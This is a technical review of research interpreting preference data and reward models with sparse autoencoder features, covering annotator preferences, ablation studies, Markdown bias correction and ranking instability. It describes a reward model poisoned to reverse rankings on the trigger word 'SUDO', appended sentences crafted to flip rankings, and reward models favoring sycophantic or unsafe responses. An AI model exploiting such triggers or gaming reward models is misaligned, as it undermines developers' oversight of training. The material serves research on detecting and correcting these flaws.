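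Finding the measurable preferences requires no human choices, so developers can check a set of responses before they pay annotators. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show why this is useful. Annotators for both received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM responses were sampled independently from 21 language models, and their features mostly describe style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt with instructions to reflect diverse values. The features of these responses describe content, such as environmental concerns, social justice, or practical steps rather than advice about mindset. Developers can therefore learn little about those values from choices between PRISM responses, even though the conversations were meant to be about values.

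Across all seven datasets, 98 of the 160 features with passing labels predicted choices. The share ranged from 7 of 22 in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the largest dataset, which makes small effects easier to detect, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that LMArena users have fewer preferences.

### What the choices favored

The table lists the features with the largest positive and negative effects in each dataset, in percentage points of win rate. The Reddit dataset pairs comments on the same post, and the preferred comment in each pair has at least twice as many upvotes as the other. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture is a collection assembled to train the Tulu 3 models.

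| Dataset | Largest positive effect | Largest negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text: +19 | Refusing the request: −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, concrete suggestions: +36 | Prose instead of lists: −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity; no actionable harmful advice: +14 each | Uncertain or evasive answers; engaging with violent or illegal requests: −14 each |
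| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment: +44 | Answering only "yes": −32 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice: +31 | Brief reply without substance: −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reflective, essay-style answer: +10 | Fulfilling a harmful request: −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language: +43 | Short, minimal response: −34 |

Many of the strongest effects are what earlier research would suggest. For example, direct, relevant answers and structured formatting predicted choices in most of the datasets. PRISM annotators disfavored responses that asserted definite opinions (−8), and more strongly disfavored responses that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic (−14). They apparently wanted the model to engage with such topics in a balanced way.

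A label can be misleading on its own. In Community Alignment, sustainability has an effect of −34 points, probably because annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, the rejected response recommended renting or buying secondhand clothes for environmental reasons. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could nevertheless learn to penalize sustainability in general, even where it is relevant to the question. Similarly, the penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF could teach a model to avoid admitting uncertainty even when it should.

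Labels can also be too coarse to explain an effect. In the Reddit data, a feature labelled as long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes has an effect of +29 points, while another labelled as detailed, multi-sentence responses with explanations has an effect of −10. The two labels are nearly the same, so the features must differ in some way the labels leave out.

### Opposite preferences in datasets that developers combine

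Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, and these can favor opposite behaviors. LMArena users voted against refusals, and in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the other response was typically sexual or otherwise harmful. Engaging with harmful requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF and by up to 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF. In the Tulu 3 mixture, fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines raised the win rate by 10 points.

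On LMArena, responses that avoided sexual descriptions or roleplay had a win rate 14 points lower. This effect did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so users' annoyance at refusals does not fully explain it. The removed pairs made up 8.8 percent of the dataset, but the refusal feature was active on 16 percent. By that count, at least 45 percent of the pairs on which the feature was active contained no explicit refusal, so it also responds to something broader than its label, perhaps evasive or cautious replies.

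Part of the contrast with HH-RLHF comes from the instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers who tested models for harmful behavior had to choose the more harmful of two responses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that a reward model trained on such choices learns to give the more harmful response the lower score. The "preferred" response in these pairs is therefore the one the crowdworkers did not pick. The −14 points partly reflect which responses the crowdworkers considered harmful, while LMArena votes reflect which responses users wanted.

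Comparing effects across datasets is difficult because each dataset has its own dictionary. Movva and colleagues therefore selected 12 general features and had a language model judge which response showed each feature more, on 10,000 pairs per dataset. The effects still differed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favored an informal tone, whereas in PRISM informality had the largest negative effect of the 12 features. A critical stance that stresses harms helped a response on Reddit but hurt it in Community Alignment.

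If half of a reward model's training pairs favor jokes and the other half disfavor them equally strongly, the best single weight for jokes is zero, which matches neither group. A reward model that also reads the prompt could learn to favor jokes only in some contexts, but then its behavior would depend on which dataset a new prompt resembles.

Humans and LLM judges can prefer different responses from the same pairs. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs from three human preference datasets, then analyzed the choices with the same type of 32-feature dictionary. Fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests had an effect on the win rate that was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 or Claude as the judge than with humans. All three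 models favored responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while humans tended to favor the opposite.

### How much of the choices the features explain

To test how much information the features capture, Movva and colleagues predicted the choices from all of a dataset's features together. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the full embeddings and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They report results for five datasets.

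| Dataset | Features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, a few labelled features recover two thirds of the reward model's gain, but the share varies widely across datasets. They predict choices in LMArena almost as well as a reward model does, but miss most of what the reward model has learned in HH-RLHF, so a feature list for that dataset is a poor guide to the choices as a whole. About 70 percent of the HH-RLHF gap lies between the full embeddings and the reward model, so a better dictionary for the same embeddings could close less than a third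 of it.

One likely reason is that the embeddings cover only the responses, so the regression gives a refusal the same weight whether the request was dangerous or harmless. Adding terms for interactions between prompt and response raised the embedding classifier's AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes only a small part of the gap. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The results therefore don't apply to a large part of what current models do.

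Wedgwood and colleagues found a larger gap for their AI judges. The sparse autoencoder's features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, while small neural networks trained on the embeddings to predict the same choices reached 0.81 to 0.84. The networks had an advantage because they also received the prompt's embedding as input. But when Wedgwood and colleagues extracted 32 features from these networks, at most six had labels that passed a fidelity test, compared with 18 for the ordinary sparse autoencoder, so much of what predicts a choice may be hard to describe in a short label.

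A second check compared features with the explanations that Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. The method never uses these explanations. For each of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the four most active features. At least one matched in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for four random inactive features. For instance, one annotator wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to read, and the feature for lists was active.

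This result supports the labels as descriptions of the responses, but it is weaker evidence that the features influenced the choice. The comparison ignored direction, so if an annotator praised a response for discussing AI, a feature labelled "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. Active features also describe how the two responses differ, and people explaining a choice naturally mention such differences.

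Three outside machine learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted choices in five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The researchers judged whether the features' labels were clear and worth investigating, not whether the labels were accurate.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices and then groups similar principles. They took the top ten features and the top ten principles on each of five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of the 50 sparse autoencoder features predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both sets were included in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles predicted choices. The principles were usually more general, and none captured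 the LMArena preference for unsafe responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, Inverse Constitutional AI did better in the joint regression, with eight significant principles compared with four significant features, so the two methods can complement each other.

### Relabeling the unsafe choices

Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to find LMArena pairs that might train a reward model to favor unsafe responses. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. They then trained reward models on the original and edited data and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward model accuracy.

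The reward model trained on the original data chose correctly on 8.9 percent of the safety questions, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After 1,000 swaps, accuracy rose to 46.2 percent. Accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

This is stronger evidence than the regression because changing the choices on these pairs changed what the reward model learned. The experiment doesn't show that finding the pairs requires a sparse autoencoder, since it has no comparison with a simpler method, such as searching for refusal phrases. The reward model trained on the changed choices still failed on more than half of the safety questions, and Movva and colleagues did not train a policy with it. *SAFER* also uses features to select training data.

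The same swaps change how LMArena ranks language models. The site's Elo ratings are based on wins and losses, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points after the swaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Preferences that differ between annotators

An average effect can hide disagreement between annotators. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate weight β for each annotator and measure how much the weights varied. Annotators differed most on prose instead of lists. This feature's average weight was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, almost twice that of any other feature. An estimated 18 percent or so of annotators prefer prose, although it has the largest negative effect in the dataset.

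They used this result to personalize predictions. Starting from the average weights, they adjusted only the weight for prose, using up to 16 conversations from each annotator. This raised AUC on the annotator's other conversations by up to 1.1 percent. When there were few conversations to learn from, choosing ones whose responses differed strongly in format worked better than choosing at random.

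The gain from personalization is small, and black-box methods may achieve a larger one, but labelled features let a developer choose what to personalize. For example, a developer can adapt the format to each user without adapting political features, which avoids training a model to tell people what they already believe. Community Alignment was the only dataset with enough choices per annotator for this test, and even its data were too sparse to personalize many features at once.

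### From the data to what a model learns

Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in a sample of reward model training data, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one response contained it. In pairs rewritten to isolate jargon from other differences, its correlation with human choices was lower. The correlation for list formatting was substantially higher in the rewritten pairs. Correlations in ordinary data can therefore overstate or understate a feature's effect.

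A reward model can learn a feature that predicts the choices even if that feature didn't cause them. But the data don't fully determine what the model learns. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma language models with identical preference data and settings. They then used the reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based model did, while the Gemma-based model ranked words about love and relationships higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking.

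Training on more data, roughly 100,000 pairs from another source, largely removed the difference between the Llama and Gemma models, but models based on Qwen still differed from both. One-word answers are far from normal use, so the size of the effect on ordinary responses is uncertain. Even so, an analysis of the preference data alone would give the same description for all of these reward models.

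Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether features in the data predict what a policy learns. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci, a public dataset, with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They took features from the language model's activations and grouped related ones into clusters. For each cluster, they compared the difference between chosen and rejected responses with the change in the model's responses after training. Predictions from the data accounted for most of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9).

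The test used prompts from Dolci and measured the outcome with the same features that made the prediction, so it doesn't establish how well such predictions carry over to other prompts. One prediction was confirmed on separate, standard safety benchmarks. The features showed that some Dolci pairs favored compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on these benchmarks than its starting point. Predictions about particular kinds of prompts were less accurate (R² = 0.58). Many of these patterns, such as flattering replies to speculative physics questions, are rare, and a typical group of prompts made up about 0.1 percent of the data.

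## Switching features off in finished reward models

To test whether a reward model uses a feature that predicts human choices, researchers can ablate the feature in the finished model and score the same responses again.

### An early study of a GPT-J reward model

Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann ran an early study of this kind, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, in July 2024. Their reward model had about 7 billion parameters, was built on the open language model GPT-J, and was trained on the HH-RLHF dialogues. They trained dictionaries on the reward model's own activations at six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), with about 32,000 features per layer.

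Ablating every feature would have taken too long, so Riggs and Brinkmann first estimated each feature's effect with attribution patching. They averaged the gradient at four points between the original and ablated activations, which is more accurate than using a single gradient. In the earlier example, where the score is a², the average gradient between a = 3 and a = 0 is 3, rather than the 6 found at a = 3, and this gives the correct effect of −9. They then ablated the 300 features with the largest estimates one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000. They searched only the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, so they could easily have missed features that matter mainly in close comparisons.

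The test of a feature's label used short answers written to activate it. If the label was right, these answers should shift the reward score in the predicted direction, and switching the feature off should undo the shift.

One feature was active on the word "know" after "I don't". In one of the dataset's pairs, ablating this feature raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged, because the feature was not active there. Among the researchers' own test answers, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both the statement that Paris is the capital of France and a joke about the user's mother. Ablation raised the score of every answer on which the feature was active, but didn't remove the whole difference in scores. Punctuation explained some of the rest, since adding it to an answer also raised the score.

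Several other features activated on parts of web addresses, such as the "://" after "https" or the slash after ".com". Answers containing made-up addresses scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris. Ablating the five most influential of these features together did not fully close this gap in scores.

Some features raised the score for equally superficial reasons. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer "France's capital is Paris" increased its score, even though the assistant was thanking itself. Riggs and Brinkmann found four features behind this effect, covering the thanks, the reply to it and the punctuation in between. Ablating all four lowered the score, but it returned to the level of the plain answer in only two of the edited versions. Answers that told the user "You're right" and admitted a mistake also scored much higher on questions about the capital of France,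 the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Ablating three features again removed only part of the gain.

Their tests on repeated text suggest that the gaps remain partly because a single tendency of the reward model can involve more features than a short list would include. Ablating the most obvious feature for repetition left a large difference in score between an answer that repeated earlier text and one that didn't. A further search found a second feature, active on punctuation after repeated text, and ablating both features nearly removed the difference in that example. The two features' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.14, so a search for near-duplicates of the first could have missed the second. Averaged over five questions and four wordings of each answer, ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases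 and none on unrelated answers. Part of the gap remained even after the researchers also ablated the next few features.

Features that were active on film titles and the names of famous people had large effects when ablated, but writing answers with such names did not change the score as Riggs expected. He suspected that the features respond to items in a list, but did not test this. Ablation can therefore confirm that a feature affects the score without confirming that its label is correct.

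### Objections from readers

In the first of several objections to the post, a commenter questioned whether the features were needed. A researcher could instead read high-scoring responses, notice that many contain "thank you", add the phrase to other responses and see whether their scores rise. As the commenter understood it, AI companies already do this. Riggs replied that features also help isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias may also remove its final punctuation, and a list of active features would reveal this. He conceded that his current method was unlikely to find all the spurious features in a large dataset. The post doesn't compare the two approaches, and its unexplained gaps show that it didn't fully isolate the effects.

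Another reader thought the features were strikingly superficial, since nobody would want a reward model to penalize web addresses as such. Perhaps the dictionary had captured only the crude parts of a more sensible computation. Riggs thought the reward model itself was poor and described its training data as inconsistent. On its training pairs, the model scored chosen responses an average of 1.36 points above rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap to a probability of about 0.80 that the chosen response is preferred. The 1.2-point effect of the "I don't know" feature above is nearly as large as this average gap.

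Riggs also expected that the reward model behind ChatGPT would not have the same problems. Later evidence suggests that the penalty for uncertainty, at least, is not limited to weak models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some of the answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

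The commenter nostalgebraist looked for the source of the penalties by counting strings in the HH-RLHF training data. The string "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230.

These counts explain the penalty for web addresses well, but they explain the penalty for "I don't know" less well. When only one response contained an address, that response lost 83 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.55 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. The response with "I don't know" lost 58 percent of the time, which corresponds to only 0.33 points, compared with the 1.2-point effect in the example. That example had one of the largest effects, and the calculation leaves out every other difference between the responses. The comparison still suggests that string counts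 would not have predicted which penalties were large.

Nobody in the thread tested how the reward model handles the 199 pairs in which a penalty for web addresses favors the wrong response. The model may rank those pairs incorrectly, other features may outweigh the penalty, or the feature may be inactive on those addresses, which would mean its label is too broad.

The strange test answers may also be weak evidence about ordinary use. According to nostalgebraist, the reward model could score reasonably on responses that a trained assistant might actually write and fail only on unusual ones. Riggs agreed that this was probably true of "Thank you. No problem!", since he believed assistants in the training data never thanked themselves. But a policy in training can move toward unusual responses if they score well. Another commenter saw this as a reason to keep the policy close to its starting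 point, which the drift penalty is meant to do.

### Suppressing Markdown features

*SteerRM* (March 2026) more systematically tests six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B for one suspected bias, a preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write an answer in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing any words. After filtering, they had 500 such pairs, divided equally between programming, mathematics, reasoning and general conversation. For each feature, they averaged the strength over all ordinary tokens in each version and subtracted the plain-text average from the Markdown average. They then ranked the features by

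strength–stability score = average difference / (variance of the difference + ε),

after rescaling the average and the variance to run from 0 to 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A feature with a rescaled average of 0.6 and variance of 0.2 scores about 3, while one with 0.9 for both scores about 1. The formula therefore favors features that respond to Markdown consistently over features that respond strongly in only a few cases.

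The formula doesn't involve the reward, so it can't show whether a feature affects the score. To test this, the researchers set the ten highest-ranked features to zero while the reward models scored responses from RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs better and worse responses in different styles. The better response has richer formatting than the worse one in Easy comparisons, the same formatting in Normal ones, and plainer formatting in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored formatting would do equally well on all three.

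| Average accuracy over six models, in percent | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Raw activation difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose by 7.3 points on average, with gains of 3.4 to 10.3 points for individual models. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell by 5.1 points. Some decline is desirable, because the models had been relying partly on formatting to pick the right answer. Normal accuracy fell by only about one point, which suggests that the models mostly kept their ability to judge content.

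But the features account for only part of the bias. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70 percent of it remained. On the Skywork model, the difference shrank as the researchers suppressed more features, up to 50, the most they tried.

The results also depend heavily on which features the researchers select. They repeated the selection for the Skywork model with different numbers of text pairs, suppressing the top ten features each time.

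| Text pairs used | Features shared with the standard ten | Change on Easy | Change on Normal | Change on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 6 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 500 | 10 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +6.8 |

*SteerRM* describes the results with 100 pairs as comparable to the standard ones, but the gain on Hard comparisons was less than a sixth as large. A few features evidently account for most of the effect.

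A weakness of SteerRM is that it adds reconstruction error as well as removing features, because it replaces the original activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. Reconstruction alone changed the Skywork model's scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. If that error had caused the improvement, suppressing a different set of ten features should have helped about as much, but the table shows that it did not.

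The features' automatic labels were often misleading. GPT-4o mini had labelled one selected feature as sections that highlight key attributes of items, but it was active on the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. The label for another feature mentioned software installation, but the feature was active on headings and code blocks, which are common in installation guides. A researcher searching the labels for formatting features would have missed both. Comparing the controlled text pairs revealed them because the two versions in each pair had the same words.

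Switching off the ten features found in the Skywork model also raised Hard accuracy in the other five models, but it lowered their accuracy on other comparisons more than it did in Skywork. In the Tulu 3 reward model, Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, while Easy accuracy fell by 37.7 and Normal accuracy by 10.4. The model then did better on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, which suggests that its preference for Markdown had become a preference for plain text. The models share a base and therefore many features, but each uses those features differently in its score, so a feature list from one reward model can't be assumed to describe another.

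Two smaller tests suggest that the method extends beyond Llama and Markdown. For a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, Hard accuracy rose by 5.7 points, while Easy accuracy fell by 4.3. In the other test, the researchers added polite phrases such as "glad to help" to the worse responses, which lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0 percent, a gain of ten pairs out of the 200 tested.

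### Was raw subtraction a fair comparison?

The last row of the results table gives the results for a method that doesn't use a sparse dictionary. The researchers averaged the difference between the Markdown and plain-text activations at each target layer and subtracted it from every response's activations. Overall accuracy fell to 51.5 percent, close to chance. *SteerRM* attributes the drop to entanglement, meaning that the average difference contains information about quality as well as format, and concludes that a sparse dictionary is necessary.

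The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the two methods differ in more than the dictionary. Suppose the activations of a Markdown response have a component of 3 along the format direction, and those of a plain response have a component of 1. The average difference is 2. Subtracting it from both gives 1 and −1, which are still 2 apart. If the rest of the network were linear, this would not change the difference between the two rewards, so any change must come from nonlinearity in later layers. By contrast, setting a feature to zero changes only the responses on which the feature is active.

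Repeating the subtraction at several layers can also remove the same formatting difference more than once. The residual stream carries each layer's output forward, so a difference that appears early can still be present many layers later. The researchers measured the average difference separately at each layer, so the later averages include what they had already subtracted. They subtracted the full average each time and did not test a smaller amount. The results for two of the models look like an overcorrection. After the subtraction, the Skywork model got 20.8 percent of Easy comparisons right and 81.5 percent of Hard ones, so it strongly favored plain text.

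A fairer alternative would remove each response's own component along the format direction. In the example, this would turn 3 and 1 into 0 and 0. Fein and colleagues used this kind of projection for other biases. They took the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of texts, scaled it to a vector p of length one, and replaced the activation vector h with

h − (p·h) p.

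The projection is applied once, at the last token of the final layer, just before the reward head. Projecting out the direction p there has the same effect on scores as removing the component along p from the reward head's weight vector w, so it resembles BiasReducer's edits to the reward head.

The projection reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the correction for uncertainty, the models preferred direct answers when they could identify the correct one, and hedged answers when they could not. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences for particular language models' writing styles, which a single direction did not capture.

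These results make entanglement a less convincing explanation for the collapse in SteerRM. A direction taken from raw activations can be useful if researchers remove it more carefully. But Fein and colleagues did not test Markdown, and nobody has yet compared their projection with SteerRM on the same reward models. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida also work without a dictionary. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, they suppress individual neurons that correlate with known biases.

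The closest comparison on Hard accuracy is BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues. The version that combines several edits raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench by an average of 8.3 points across five other reward models. Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies with an edited reward model. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the edits reduced unnecessary length and sycophancy while keeping response quality about the same. SteerRM was tested only on ranking existing responses, so its effect on a policy is unknown.

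### Why the search stopped at layer 9

*SteerRM* searched for format features only in layers 0 to 9 of the model's 32. The base-model dictionaries came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and the researchers first tested how well these dictionaries reconstructed the Skywork reward model's activations. Up to layer 9, the errors were small and between 34 and 50 features were active on average. From layer 10 onward, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude, and both the number of active features and the change in the reward score varied erratically.

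The appendix contains evidence against the suggested explanation that features from the base model no longer fit the later layers because reward training changes those layers most. The dictionaries performed about as well on the reward model as on the base model, in reconstruction error and number of active features. If the fit in later layers is also poor on the base model, reward training cannot be the main cause. The base model has no reward head, so this comparison can't show whether training affected how well the dictionaries preserve the score.

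Several other explanations are possible. Activations tend to grow in later layers, which increases the squared error even when the relative error stays the same. The extremely large activations that Delisle and Tan described could also distort the measure. Later layers may also be harder to describe with a sparse dictionary. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Riggs and Brinkmann's dictionaries for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed less of the variance, even though they were trained directly on a reward model. At layer 20, the reconstructed vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals but missed much of the variance. This can happen when all activation vectors share a large component, because a dictionary can reproduce that component without capturing how activations differ between texts.

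The search covered only layers 0 to 9, so the results can't show whether later layers also contain format features. Most of the 100 highest-ranked candidates were in layers 1 to 3, which is consistent with Markdown symbols being easy to recognize in early layers.

The cutoff matters even more for judgments such as correctness or helpfulness. Base-model dictionaries that work only up to layer 9 can describe some of the information behind these judgments, such as formatting, but they can't describe the late layers, where most of the Skywork model's score difference appears according to Nadaf's measurements. Describing those layers requires dictionaries trained on the reward model's later layers and a separate check that they preserve its scores.

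### Features that change when the meaning does not

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses dictionaries trained on the reward models themselves to look for features behind unstable rankings. A ranking is unstable if the reward model ranks two responses correctly but reverses the ranking after a change that should not matter.

The researchers produced such reversals in three ways. The first was paraphrasing. They used gradients to find the five most influential tokens in each response, had GPT-4o reword the text at those positions, and repeated this until the ranking reversed, up to 15 times. The second method added a sentence to the end of each response, warning that the better response might be harmful and endorsing the worse one as helpful and safe. These sentences add a claim to the text, but a good reward model's ranking should not depend on that claim alone. The third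 method applied only to a deliberately poisoned reward model, which had learned to give the wrong ranking when the prompt contained the word "SUDO".

Paraphrasing reversed the Llama-based Skywork model's ranking on 41 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs it had ranked correctly, and the added sentences did so on 36 percent. The trigger word reversed 92.5 percent of the poisoned model's correct rankings.

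For each feature, the researchers measured the difference in strength between the better and worse responses, before and after the change. A feature is stable if this difference hardly shifts and unstable if it shifts by more than a high threshold. A relatively small group of features shifted a great deal while many others barely moved, whereas the shifts in the raw activations were spread more evenly.

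### Detecting the unstable features

To detect altered pairs, the researchers trained a small neural network on features from layer 12 and an identical network on the raw activations. On HH-RLHF, the feature-based network recognized paraphrased pairs with 92 to 95 percent accuracy across four reward models, compared with 51 to 56 percent for the network trained on raw activations. The raw-activation network was better at detecting sentences added to the end, at 69 to 79 percent, but the feature-based network was still more accurate, at 94 to 98 percent.

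The features are computed from the raw activations, so they can't contain information that those activations lack. But both networks received only the difference between the two responses, which may have put the raw activations at a disadvantage. If a trigger word in the shared prompt shifts both activation vectors by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the shift. Features can preserve a trace of it, because the encoder sets negative strengths to zero before the subtraction. This could help explain why the raw network detected the trigger word with only 54 percent accuracy, compared with 93 percent for the feature-based one. A test with both complete activation vectors as input would show whether it does.

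The detector succeeded partly by recognizing how the researchers had made the changes. When they used Claude instead of GPT-4o to paraphrase, accuracy for the Llama-based model fell from 94.6 to 72.5 percent. New warning and endorsement sentences reduced it from 93.9 to 83.1 percent. Both results were still well above the 53.5 and 54.9 percent for raw activations.

### Restoring the original ranking

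The researchers tried two ways to restore the correct rankings. One suppresses the 200 features with the most abnormal activity. The other leaves the activations unchanged and adds a learned correction to the reward score, which is a weighted sum of all the normalized features. They trained the correction to restore the right ranking on altered pairs and to stay near zero on unaltered ones. For comparison, they subtracted the average difference between the altered and unaltered raw activations.

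The table gives some of the results on HH-RLHF. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of reversed rankings that the method restored. The second is the percentage of unaltered pairs that the reward model still ranked correctly, which was 100 before the intervention.

| Reward model and change | Raw subtraction | Feature suppression | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B: paraphrase | 8.0 / 93.2 | 29.5 / 85.8 | 20.5 / 93.8 |
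| Skywork, Llama 8B: added sentences | 10.3 / 86.5 | 25.2 / 83.9 | 81.3 / 96.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B: paraphrase | 28.6 / 79.8 | 44.0 / 76.8 | 33.3 / 93.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B: added sentences | 40.8 / 47.6 | 60.5 / 74.8 | 95.2 / 93.9 |
| Poisoned 7B model: trigger word | 0.8 / 98.1 | 95.1 / 95.6 | 21.3 / 97.7 |

Feature suppression worked extremely well against the trigger word, which activates a small, distinctive group of features. Against paraphrases, neither feature-based method restored half of the rankings in the table. The learned correction was best against added sentences and usually did little harm to unaltered pairs.

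Suppressing features could reduce accuracy on other tasks. For the Qwen-based model, suppression calibrated on HH-RLHF paraphrases lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to 59.6 percent. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.2 to 37.2 percent, while accuracy on safety stayed about the same. This may be because the dictionary was trained only on HH-RLHF dialogues, many of which concern harmful requests and few of which involve mathematics. With the learned correction, overall accuracy remained at 83.0 percent.

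In a control experiment on the poisoned model, the researchers suppressed 200 random features instead of the 200 most abnormal ones. Suppressing random features restored 14.1 percent of rankings against the trigger word, compared with 95.1 percent for the selected features. Against added sentences, the figures were 27.0 and 50.4 percent. Against paraphrases, they were 34.8 and 35.4 percent, so selecting the features made almost no difference there.

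Random suppression may have worked as well as it did because of how the researchers made the paraphrases. They stopped rewording as soon as the ranking reversed, which would leave many pairs with nearly equal scores. Almost any disturbance could then reverse some of these rankings again. A restored ranking is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the cause of the error, unless the method clearly outperforms random suppression.

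Further controls separate the effect of the features from the effect of learning a correction. In the poisoned model, subtracting raw activations restored 21.9 percent of rankings after sentences were added. A learned correction restored 74.9 percent when based on raw activations and 92.0 percent when based on features. Most of the improvement thus came from learning the correction, and using features added another 17 points.

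The raw subtraction was also a weak baseline because, as in SteerRM, it shifts both responses by a constant vector. The researchers varied the amount subtracted, but the smallest they tried was the full average difference, and they chose five times that for the main comparison.

When the researchers trained the learned correction on a mixture of all three kinds of change, it restored only 17.1 percent of the poisoned model's reversed HH-RLHF rankings, while feature suppression restored 78.0 percent. Training the correction also requires altered pairs whose correct ranking is already known.

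## Retraining tests and reward models built from features

Ablation tests a feature in a finished reward model. Two other tests of a feature description are more demanding. One is to change the training data according to the features and see whether a reward model trained on the new data differs from the original as predicted. The other is to build a reward model that computes its score from features alone.

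### How SAFER finds safety features

In *SAFER*, released in July 2025 and revised in 2026, Shi, Xie and colleagues apply the data test to safety. They trained Llama 3.2-based reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through the reward model.

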